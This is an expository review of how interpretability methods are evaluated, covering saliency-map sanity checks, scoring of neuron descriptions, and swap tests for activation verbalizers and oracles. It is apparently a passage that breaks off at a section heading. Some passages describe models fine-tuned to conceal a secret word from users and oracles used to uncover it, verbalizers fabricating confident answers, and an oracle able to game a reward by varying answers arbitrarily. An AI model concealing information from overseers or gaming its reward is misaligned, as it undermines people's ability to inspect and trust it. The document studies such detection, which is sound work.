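An edge detector marks sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps and found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. The edges in a photograph of a bird are mostly on the bird, so a person who already knows the right answer can easily mistake them for an explanation of the classifier's decision.

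An edge detector would do very well in a swap test between images, since the outline of a bird fits that photograph and hardly any other. Only a swap of the model shows that the outline doesn't depend on the model. Text inversion by an activation oracle has the same weakness. The two cases may be more than analogous, because Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that Guided Backpropagation, a saliency method, also seems to partially reconstruct its input.

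Their analysis of a very small network suggests why untrained weights can produce edges. The network slides one 3×3 filter with weights $w$ over the image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of sky, all the $a$ values are the same, so every pixel has the same gradient. At the edge of a wing the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient changes with it. This happens with any filter, including a random one.

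A saliency method can fail the test on one task and pass it on another, so Adebayo and colleagues went too far when they concluded that some of the methods are independent of the model. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built tasks whose images contain more than one object, such as a digit and a shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these tasks, since its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. It probably failed earlier because many ordinary photographs contain one main object, so a trained network and a random one have much the same edges to pick out.

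### Why a faithful map may change less than noise

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that the weight test disagreed with another common test, occlusion. In an occlusion test, the researcher blurs the parts of the image that a map ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's score falls. On three classifiers, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the gradient methods in the occlusion test but did worse in the weight test. Occlusion is also imperfect because blurred images are unlike the ones the classifier learned from, but the disagreement was large enough to need an explanation.

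Part of the cause is that noise scores well. Researchers often compare two maps, $A$ and $B$, with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which they compute patch by patch from the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$. Apart from two small constants that keep the fractions stable, the index is

$$\text{SSIM}\approx\frac{2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}\cdot\frac{2\mu_A\mu_B}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2}$$

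For two patches with equal means and equal variances, this similarity equals their correlation. Suppose half the variance of a map is signal and half is noise, and new weights replace only the noise. The similarity is then 0.5, even though the signal is the same. A map of pure noise scores about 0, the best possible result on the test. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, and Binder and colleagues argue that this is why gradient methods do so well on it.

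Running a saliency method twice on the same classifier, without a swap, would identify a method that generates random maps, because its two maps would be unrelated. This check would miss noisy gradients, which are the same every time for a given image and set of weights.

Randomising from the output downwards also leaves much of the classifier's processing in place, which is the other part of the cause. If the lower layers, which keep their weights, do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can respond to it. A faithful map should therefore leave the grass unmarked both before and after the randomisation. Binder and colleagues confirmed this with VGG-16, another photograph classifier, by randomising everything above layer 12. The LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course, and left the lake and the grass unmarked as before.

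Large internal values also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues consider a neuron that adds up its inputs with random weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Suppose every input in one group is at least $K$ times as large as every input in another. If the large inputs add up to a positive contribution, the chance that the small ones match or exceed it is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of small inputs}}{\text{number of large inputs}}}$$

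With groups of equal size and $K=10$, this is about 3%. With a hundred small inputs for every large one, it rises to 25%, so the effect is weaker when only a few inputs are large. The result also covers only a single neuron, and the evidence that it extends to whole networks comes from the experiments.

Binder and colleagues randomised individual layers of ResNet-34, which has skip connections that carry values past a layer unchanged. They found that the network's scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. A saliency map that changed completely would misrepresent a classifier that had partly stayed the same.

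Critics of the weight-randomisation test still accept that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They propose using the test only to check whether a map changes at all. Ranking methods by the size of the change favours noisy maps and penalises maps that correctly show what the randomisation left intact.

### Two revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix the measurement with two versions of the weight test, which they call the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). They had introduced both versions in a 2023 workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*.

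Smooth MPRT reduces noise in the maps before comparing those from the original classifier with those from the randomised one. The researcher makes, say, 50 copies of an image with slight random disturbances, computes a map for each, and averages the maps. Noise that varies from copy to copy largely cancels, while stable structure remains. Hedström and colleagues also randomise from the input upwards, so that the early layers no longer pass intact features to the later ones. Averaging raised the similarity scores of the gradient methods most, as one would expect if noise had made them look more sensitive to randomisation than they were. Differences between methods remained, with the largest difference in SSIM falling from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

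Efficient MPRT drops the pairwise comparison and randomises the whole network at once, which also avoids the question of layer order. It measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat{e})-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map for the randomised network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, $q$ is 0.25. The reasoning is that a randomised network has less definite outputs, so a faithful map of it should contain less information. A map that was already noise can't become much more disordered, so it should score near zero.

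Efficient MPRT has its own weakness, because a histogram doesn't record where the values are. If a map highlights a bird before the randomisation and an equally large patch of sky afterwards, the two histograms can be identical and $q$ can be zero, even though the map has changed completely.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods and a random map on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, moved above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad in the ranking. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The random map scored lower than under the original test, as it should, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP ranked slightly below it.

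The researchers also checked how reliable the tests were, by seeing whether the results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The original test never scored best of the three in 16 comparisons. But the highest score for any test was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many of the differences were small relative to their variation. The revised tests are improvements, but they do not make the ranking of methods dependable.

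The maps from all ten methods changed at least somewhat when the weights did, so every method passes if the test is a simple yes or no. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes sensitivity to the weights as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Meeting it is weak evidence that a map is informative, since noise also meets it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the original top-down test on a new classifier, found low similarity after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", a conclusion the test can't support.

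The same caution applies to verbalizers. An activation from a network with random weights would be unlike anything in a verbalizer's training, so the explanation would almost certainly change. That would show that the verbalizer receives the activation, but very little about whether its usual explanations are right. Passing the test is more informative when the donor differs from the target model in one known respect, like the networks that Yona and Greenfeld trained on different labels.

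### Scoring neuron descriptions by simulation

Early work on language models had the opposite problem, because it scored how well an explanation fitted its own subject but not how well it fitted other subjects. Bills and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. A neuron is a single unit in one of the model's layers, and its value at each token is a single number. A typical description is "years, specifically four-digit years".

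To score a description, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's value at each token of ten text excerpts. Five contained tokens with some of the neuron's highest values, and five were random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. For a neuron described as responding to years, the score is close to 1 if both the predicted and actual values are high on years and low elsewhere.

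Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that a wrong description can get a perfect score. For example, a neuron might activate only on "2000" while its description says "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%. Random excerpts are therefore easy negatives, as random donors are in a swap test.

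To find such mistakes, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the collection. For each neuron, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to check whether these fit the description.

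The neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons. One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on a Wednesday but not on a Thursday. The average F1 score, which combines the two rates and is 1 for a perfect description, was 0.56. Across these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the GPT-4 score. A weak correlation is not surprising, since all the neurons had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, but within that range a higher score did not indicate a better description.

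### The same description on other neurons

Huang and colleagues then made swapped pairs by matching each description with a randomly chosen neuron. The average F1 fell to 0.00, giving a swap gap of 0.56. This is strong evidence that the descriptions depend on their neurons. But the descriptions were wrong about a large share of the phrases, so a description can contain real information about a neuron and still be too inaccurate to rely on.

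A description might also be true of a group of neurons, so the researchers trained a probe to predict from several neurons at once whether a phrase fit the description. They compared random neurons with those whose descriptions were closest in meaning to the one under test:

| Neurons given to the probe | F1, random neurons | F1, similar descriptions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
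| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.04 |

The 16 neurons selected by their descriptions give the best result, 0.73, but 16 random neurons do almost as well. Most of the score must come from the probe's ability to find the concept in almost any collection of neurons, and very little from the descriptions. Without the column for random neurons, the results would look like steady progress. A probe that labels every test phrase as a match also gets an F1 of 0.67 if half of the phrases fit the description. A high score therefore has to be compared with a mismatched baseline that uses the same probe and the same number of neurons.

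Huang and colleagues used the neurons with similar descriptions as additional inputs to the probe. They could also have used these neurons as donors, to serve as hard negatives. If the description "four-digit years" fits a neuron described as "dates and numbers" as well as it fits its own neuron, it identifies a family of neurons but doesn't distinguish its own neuron from the rest.

The researchers also tested whether the neurons affect GPT-2 XL's output. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. They replaced a neuron's value with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should become 2001. They built similar tasks about unit conversion, comparing numbers, verb tense and capital cities, and swapped groups of neurons ranging from 1% to 100% of a set.

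Here too, the result would be misleading without a baseline, because swapping more neurons had a larger effect however Huang and colleagues chose them. Swapping all of them had an effect in every task. Swapping neurons chosen by their GPT-4 scores had about the same effect as swapping random ones, except for numbers, where the effect was somewhat larger. The researchers chose a third group by measuring which neurons had high values on the relevant words and low values on others. Swapping these had a much larger effect than swapping either of the other groups. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

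The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. The descriptions were therefore a poor guide to which neurons the model relied on in these tasks. A description could still be true, since a neuron may reliably activate on years while many others carry the same information.

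## PersonaQA and the problem of answers that need no activation

In the neuron experiments, a probe on 16 random neurons did almost as well as one on 16 chosen neurons. Verbalizers need a similar baseline, and the obvious one is a language model that receives the question and the original text but no activation. If it does as well as the verbalizer, the benchmark can't show that reading activations revealed anything about the target model.

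*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison. In philosophy, knowledge about an agent's state is privileged if others can't observe it directly. For language models, Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting internal states but not by prompting the model. That definition, read strictly, would exclude the facts in their main experiment, because the target model usually states them when asked. In practice they use a weaker standard and count information as privileged if nobody could get it from the input text alone.

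### Answering from the text alone

They tested two methods. Patchscopes needs no training. The researcher inserts the activation of the last input token into a language model as it processes a prompt such as "The official currency of", and lets the model continue the text. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a forerunner of activation oracles, trains a verbalizer on LatentQA, a dataset of questions about instructions that a model has received. LIT inserts the activations of all input tokens from one layer into the verbalizer.

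Earlier papers had evaluated both methods on short factual tasks. In one task, the target model reads a phrase about the back of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the verbalizer, which does not see the phrase, has to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens of the output. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as target, verbalizer and baseline, and averaged the results over layers 1 to 15.

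| Task | Examples | LIT | Patchscopes | Text, no activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country of a dish | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
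| Average | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

On average, LIT only tied with the baseline, a model given no activation. Li and colleagues conclude that neither method beats the baseline, but LIT did significantly better than it on both athlete tasks. Part of that lead may come from the 20-token limit, which penalises the baseline's wordier answers. With another model, Ministral-8B, the baseline averaged 0.68 and LIT 0.61.

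The Patchscopes scores are unreliable in any case. When Li and colleagues ran the same experiment one job after another instead of in parallel, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

Despite the tie, the verbalizers had to get the country from their activations, because the question about the currency doesn't mention New Zealand. But the input text names the country, and they had learned its currency in training. A high score on this task therefore shows only that something in the input can still be identified from the activation.

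Sometimes the verbalizer's answer depends even less on the activation. In one example, Li and colleagues wrote in the question that the official currency "must be" the shekel. LIT answered that it was "indeed the Shekel", although the activations came from the phrase about the New Zealand coin. When they instead suggested the forint and said they weren't sure, LIT named the New Zealand dollar.

### Text inversion

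Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues say in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that text inversion makes activation oracles hard to evaluate. A verbalizer can recover the input text and answer from it without writing the text out, so an evaluator can't tell from the answer alone whether the verbalizer used recovered text.

Li and colleagues checked whether the activations contain enough information to rebuild the input text. They trained separate models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. With the activations of every token, the reconstructions were almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original wording. With one activation, the best score was 13. Those reconstructions kept the shape of the sentence but often lost the names, as when "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving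 to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

Li and colleagues then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model, with no activations, and asked it the factual questions. With the near-perfect reconstructions, its score on each of the six tasks was within 0.01 of its score with the real text. They say that inversion always outperforms verbalization when both use a single layer, but LIT still scored 0.10 and 0.07 higher on the athlete tasks. With reconstructions from one activation, the model beat a comparable version of Patchscopes on five of the six tasks, for instance by 0.44 to 0.11 on currencies.

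Text inversion also passes a swap test with random donors. Replacing the activations from the New Zealand phrase with those from a phrase about Japan correctly changes the answer from dollar to yen, but anyone with the two texts could work out both answers. Using more random donors would not fix this, because the text determines the activation. The test needs facts that are stored in the target model and can't be worked out from the text.

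### How PersonaQA works

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA to supply such facts. They invented 72 people and gave each a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o to write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts. They trained a target model on these texts but did not show them to the verbalizer.

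In the PersonaQA test, the trained target model receives only the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz". A verbalizer then tries to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for" using the model's saved activations. The input sentence doesn't mention a country, so a correct answer can't simply repeat it.

It can still come from a guess, because names suggest countries. Li and colleagues therefore made three versions of the dataset:

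- In the original version, the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the same names have attributes taken from other people. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France, eats Argentine barbecue and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, everything is invented. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

The shuffled version separates what the target model learned from what the verbalizer would guess. The verbalizer should answer "France" if it reports what the target learned, and "Pakistan" if it recovers the name and guesses. In the original version it should answer "Pakistan" either way, so a correct answer doesn't show which it did.

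The test makes sense only if the target model has learned the facts. Li and colleagues checked this for the fantasy version by asking the target directly. Its accuracy ranged from 50% for board games to 92% for music genres, with 86% for countries. An untrained model got none right.

### The main results

| Version | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
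| Original | Text, no activation | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Original | Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Original | LIT | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | Text, no activation | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled | Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Shuffled | LIT | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
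| Fantasy | All three | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the original version, LIT named the right country twice as often as the model without activations, but its score fell from 0.72 to 0.03 on the shuffled version. This drop suggests that LIT's lead did not come from privileged information. With Ministral, LIT's accuracy fell further, from 100% on the original version to 1% on the shuffled one. The Ministral baseline scored only 0.03 on the original version, mostly because it refused to answer or ran past the 20-token limit. A researcher who relied on that baseline alone would have concluded that LIT was reading the target's knowledge almost perfectly.

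Patchscopes kept some of its score for sports and board games on the shuffled version. The reason is probably the scoring rule. Patchscopes inserts each activation into all 32 layers of the verbalizer in turn, producing 32 outputs, and Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any of them contained it. If each output had an independent 1% chance of containing the right board game, the score would be

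$$1-0.99^{32}\approx 0.275$$

which is close to the observed 0.27. To test this explanation, Li and colleagues prompted a Llama model without activations 32 times and applied the same rule. It scored 0.19 for sports and 0.19 for board games, and its scores for the other attributes were also close to those of Patchscopes.

### Exchanging the labels

Low scores on the shuffled version show that LIT didn't report what the target model had learned, but they don't show what it output instead. To find out, Li and colleagues scored the same kind of answers against the other version's labels. The table below combines these results for LIT with those from the main experiment.

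| Target model trained on | Labels used for scoring | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Original | Shuffled | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Shuffled | Original | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

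LIT scored well whenever the labels were the original ones, regardless of the target model's training data. A verbalizer that reported what the target had learned would instead score well when the labels matched that training data. When the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, LIT gave the country his name suggests, as it did for 94% of the people.

This is a swap test that keeps the text the same and changes the model. Averaged over the six attributes, the swap gap is −0.04 for LIT and −0.002 for Patchscopes. By this measure, neither method's answers depended on what the target model had learned about these people. Swapping two people in the same model would have made LIT look much better, because it would name a different country for a different name.

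If LIT only recovered the name and guessed, it should have done equally well with both target models, but it scored 0.72 on the one whose training agreed with the guess and 0.94 on the other. Li and colleagues do not discuss this difference. Perhaps the two rounds of training changed how easily LIT could recover the name. Such details probably affect the exact scores, but they are unlikely to explain the fall from 0.94 to 0.03 when only the labels change.

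The result has another possible explanation. The target and the verbalizer both come from the Llama family, so the target presumably associated the name Aziz with Pakistan before the experiment. Training on the shuffled biographies may not have erased that association. An activation for "My name is Mohammad Aziz" may still contain it, and the target may retrieve "France" only when asked about a country. In that case, "Pakistan" would correctly describe the activation but misstate what the target learned from the biographies about this person.

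### A verbalizer that knows more than its target

Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the verbalizer's own knowledge by reversing the arrangement. They trained the verbalizer on a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people, then had it interpret activations from an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on that data. A verbalizer that only translated activations should score zero. LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45 on the six attributes, and Patchscopes scored between 0.24 and 0.50.

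Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses. The larger dataset has at most ten possible answers per attribute, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, and Patchscopes again had 32 attempts. But all of the answers came from the verbalizer's training, since the target model had never encountered a country called Veloria.

LIT averaged 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35 when the target had learned about the fantasy world, compared with 0.27 and 0.37 when it had not. The comparison is rough, because the verbalizer had not been trained on the people in the first test but apparently had been trained on those in the second. Still, there is no sign that what the target had learned improved the answers.

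Li and colleagues conclude that a verbalizer may have to train on the same data as its target to describe it, but their scores don't establish this. After training on the fantasy world, the verbalizer knew the list of possible answers, and guessing from a short list is enough to raise a score above zero.

Another experiment used Patchscopes to describe people from the shuffled dataset and varied which models had trained on it. With an untrained verbalizer, accuracy was 1–3% whether or not the target had trained on the dataset. When both models had, accuracy rose to between 19% and 35%, depending on the layer. The results omit the decisive case, a trained verbalizer with an untrained target. A score of around 30% there would mean that the knowledge came from the verbalizer, while a score of 2% would mean that the target had contributed.

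### Reconstructing the text openly

Text inversion is a problem mainly because someone reading an answer can't see it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes it a separate, visible step. In the paper's system, AVPO, a model called the inverter receives one activation, from the last token of a text, and reconstructs the text without seeing any question. A separate language model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. A user can read the reconstruction and check whether it contains any support for an answer.

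The inverter first learns to reproduce the source text word for word. This treats every word as equally important, so Zhao and colleagues add a second round of training. For each activation, the inverter writes eight reconstructions, and each gets a reward

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

where $G$ measures whether the reconstruction supports a correct answer about the main point of the text, $D$ does the same for a detail, and $A$ measures the overlap in names and numbers. The inverter then learns to prefer reconstructions with high rewards over those with low ones.

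Zhao and colleagues compared AVPO with earlier verbalizers on 1,560 short texts of six types, including news, scientific papers and chat messages. The activations in this table come from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Verbalizer or inverter | Main point | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.380 | 0.465 |
| LatentQA training (LIT) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.422 | 0.527 |
| UAV, an earlier method from the same group | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.454 | 0.531 |
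| AVPO, word-for-word training only | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.415 | 0.500 |
| AVPO, four rounds of preference training | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.593 | 0.624 |
| AVPO, four rounds of preference training | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.623 |

AVPO's largest gains over the best earlier method are 17.1 percentage points for the main point, with the Qwen inverter, and 9.3 for details, with the Llama inverter. AVPO had an advantage in this comparison because Qwen3-32B, which judged the answers, had also supplied the rewards during training. But AVPO still did better in a separate test on harmful requests with a different judge, identifying the intent with a score of 0.77 against 0.66 for the best earlier method.

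All of these scores measure text inversion, or how much of the input a method recovers. On PersonaQA, a perfect reconstruction would read "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the second model would have to guess the country from the name. When Li and colleagues tried this approach with their own inverter, it scored the same as the model given the real text on the original version and close to zero on the shuffled version.

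AVPO fabricates less than earlier verbalizers. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes and asked for the patient's name. The earlier verbalizers fabricated a name 87% to 99% of the time, while AVPO did so 10% of the time. However, AVPO named the right patient only 3% of the time, so it mostly avoided errors by giving no name. Its low fabrication rate probably comes from the two-stage design, in which the second model can detect that the reconstruction contains no name. Preference training doesn't explain the low rate, because the inverter's rate was already 6% before that training.

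Preference training also had drawbacks. The share of Llama's reconstructions that were at least half repetition rose from under 1% to 28%. On the patient summaries, accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same accuracy the second model achieved with no reconstruction. Without that baseline, 70% would have looked moderately good.

### How much the low scores prove

One reply to Li and colleagues is that their verbalizers were weak. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled test with 100 people and tried their activation oracles on it. For the three open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer to about 14% with the full training data. Accuracy for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%, although training on more kinds of data made no clear difference for that model. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared a given answer, so repeating one common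 answer would score around 5%. The better oracles therefore seem to recover some facts that are in neither the text nor their own training.

Bauer and colleagues blame part of the weakness on LatentQA. Many of its questions concern details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, so training on them can reward text inversion or guessing. They replaced it with questions about how a model's written reasoning continues, choosing ones that are hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from the model's activations. This raised the chance-adjusted score on their own tests from 0.244 to 0.310.

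The facts may also be missing from the activations. A model probably doesn't need to retrieve Mohammad Aziz's favourite board game to process the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz". Karvonen and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but scored near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the knowledge may not be available in every context. The probes that Li and colleagues trained on the larger fantasy dataset scored only 0.18 to 0.38. If a probe trained for one attribute does so poorly, a verbalizer's low score is weak evidence that the verbalizer is at fault.

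The choice of layers and tokens matters too. Li and colleagues read only layers 1 to 15 of a 32-layer model. Bauer and colleagues, using a different model, got their best single-layer results at 62% of its depth, and better results with five neighbouring layers. They also asked oracles why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracles' average grade was 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second grade was higher than the target model's own when it was given the full text and the same question. The older benchmarks couldn't show this kind of advantage over a text-only reader, although a stronger reader of the same text might do as well as the oracles.

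These replies explain why a verbalizer might fail to answer "France", but they don't justify the answer "Pakistan". If the activation lacks the fact, a reliable verbalizer should indicate that. A user who sees only the confident answer can't tell that it is a guess.

Recovering the input can also be useful in itself. Someone may have stored activations without the text, or may want to know how much of a private message another person could recover from them. Even when the text is available, a reconstruction can show which parts of the text survive at a given layer and token. It is weaker evidence about what has been lost because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the inverter may fail to recover information that is still there. In all these cases, text inversion is the goal, and a random swap is a reasonable first check.

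To test claims about what the target model knows, Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs that the target and the verbalizer answer differently. The verbalizer first answers from the text, then receives the target's activations for the same text. If its answer changes to the target's, that is evidence that it read the target's knowledge, because the text stayed the same.

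## Activation oracles tested with the same words in different states

A swap between two texts changes both the words and the internal state, so an oracle that recovers the words can answer correctly after the swap. A stricter test keeps the words the same and changes only the state, either by putting the same words after different beginnings or by running one text through differently trained target models.

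### The same tokens after different beginnings

Suppose two versions of a text end with "She said she would think about it overnight." The earlier sentences describe a marriage proposal in one version and a job offer in the other. The tester saves activations only from the last sentence, which has the same tokens in both, and asks the oracle what the woman is thinking about. An oracle that recovers only these tokens has no basis for giving different answers.

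Bauer and colleagues included a test of this kind, "Not Just Reading Tokens", in AObench, their set of eleven evaluations for activation oracles. It takes activations from identical tokens with different earlier contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. They used AObench to compare successive versions of their oracle as they added new conversational training data, activations from several layers, training text written by the target model itself, and stronger injection. The average chance-adjusted score across all the evaluations rose from 0.244 for the original recipe to 0.435 for the full one. They call the improvement on the same-token test significant, but they show its scores only in a chart, without exact values.

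As with any swap, each answer should match its own context, not merely differ from the other. Passing doesn't rule out text inversion, because the activations over the last sentence carry information about earlier sentences. An oracle could recover the word "proposal" from those activations and base its answer on that word. A pass shows only that the oracle used more than the tokens at which the tester saved the activations. In one run, Bauer and colleagues trained a comparison model that received all the text up to that point but no activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they don't consider this run strong evidence. If the result held up, they argue, an oracle would be no better as a monitor than a model that reads the text, but it could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information and help compare models.

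They also tried training an oracle with what they called a swap test. The reward depended on five criteria, including whether the answer changed when the activations came from a meaningfully different context. This improved some evaluation scores and lowered others. They attributed much of the difficulty to the judge model, which could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones. An oracle can also earn the reward for changed answers by varying them arbitrarily.

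### One text, five secret words

Recovering the earlier context no longer helps an oracle if the target models differ and the whole text is the same. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained 20 versions of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game. Each version learned to use one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. Cooperative versions gave hints about the word, while strict versions usually refused direct requests for it. The researchers trained half of each group only on the game and the other half on an equal mix of the game and ordinary conversation.

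In the same-text condition, every model receives the request "Give me a hint about your secret word." The researchers supply a neutral reply, such as "I understand." They save the activations over the reply and ask the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" In the off-topic condition, the model answers an unrelated question, such as what 15 times 27 is.

An oracle that ignores the activations will give the same answer for all five secret words, so if each answer names only one word, it can't be right more than 20% of the time on average. The standard oracle, which was trained only on activations from the original Qwen3-8B, was right 68% of the time for the cooperative models that were trained only on the game. Its success ranged from 34% for "leaf" to 98% for "book". This is good evidence that the oracle detected something about the model that can't be learned from the text.

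The oracle did much worse on strict models in the same condition. For those trained only on the game, it named "book" 9% of the time and never named the other four words. In the off-topic condition, it failed every time on every model in both groups. Bersia and Gaintseva treat this condition as a negative control, where success would suggest guessing or fabrication. But guessing can't produce five different right answers for five models, so consistent success would also have been evidence that the oracle was reading their internal states. Its failures do show that it doesn't name these five words out of habit.

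The researchers then trained new oracles on activations from the secret-word models. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model became worse at reading that model, though one might expect the training to help. The table shows how often the oracles named the right word for cooperative models trained only on the game, averaged over the five words.

| Condition | Standard oracle | Oracle trained on a model with another word | Oracle trained on a model with the same word |
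|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| User demands the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| User asks the model to think of the word | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Same text | 68% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Off-topic | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Bersia and Gaintseva present the figures in the first row as averages over all the conditions, but their results for individual words show that the figures come from the hint condition alone. They conclude that an oracle develops a blind spot for the word that was present throughout its training. The first three rows support this, since oracles did much better on other models' words than on their own. The same-text row offers little support, because the new oracles failed on almost every word there. In the models trained on a mix of data, the same-text averages were 84% for the standard oracle, 33% for oracles trained on another word, and 15% for those trained on the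 same word, so oracles again did worse on the word they were trained on.

A model with two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", allows a cleaner comparison because all the oracles receive the same activations. When the model gave hints, the standard oracle assigned a probability of 0.060 to "leaf" and 0.320 to "moon". The oracle trained on the "leaf" model assigned 0.011 and 0.239, and the one trained on the "moon" model assigned 0.069 and 0.143. Relative to the standard oracle, each gave its own word a much larger proportional reduction. The "leaf" oracle's probability was 82% lower for "leaf" and 25% lower for "moon", while the "moon" oracle's was 55% lower for "moon" and slightly higher for "leaf". Bersia and Gaintseva instead compare the two words within each oracle and say that the "moon" oracle gave "moon" a lower probability than "leaf", but their numbers show that it gave "moon" the higher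 probability.

### A word that a probe finds and the oracle does not name

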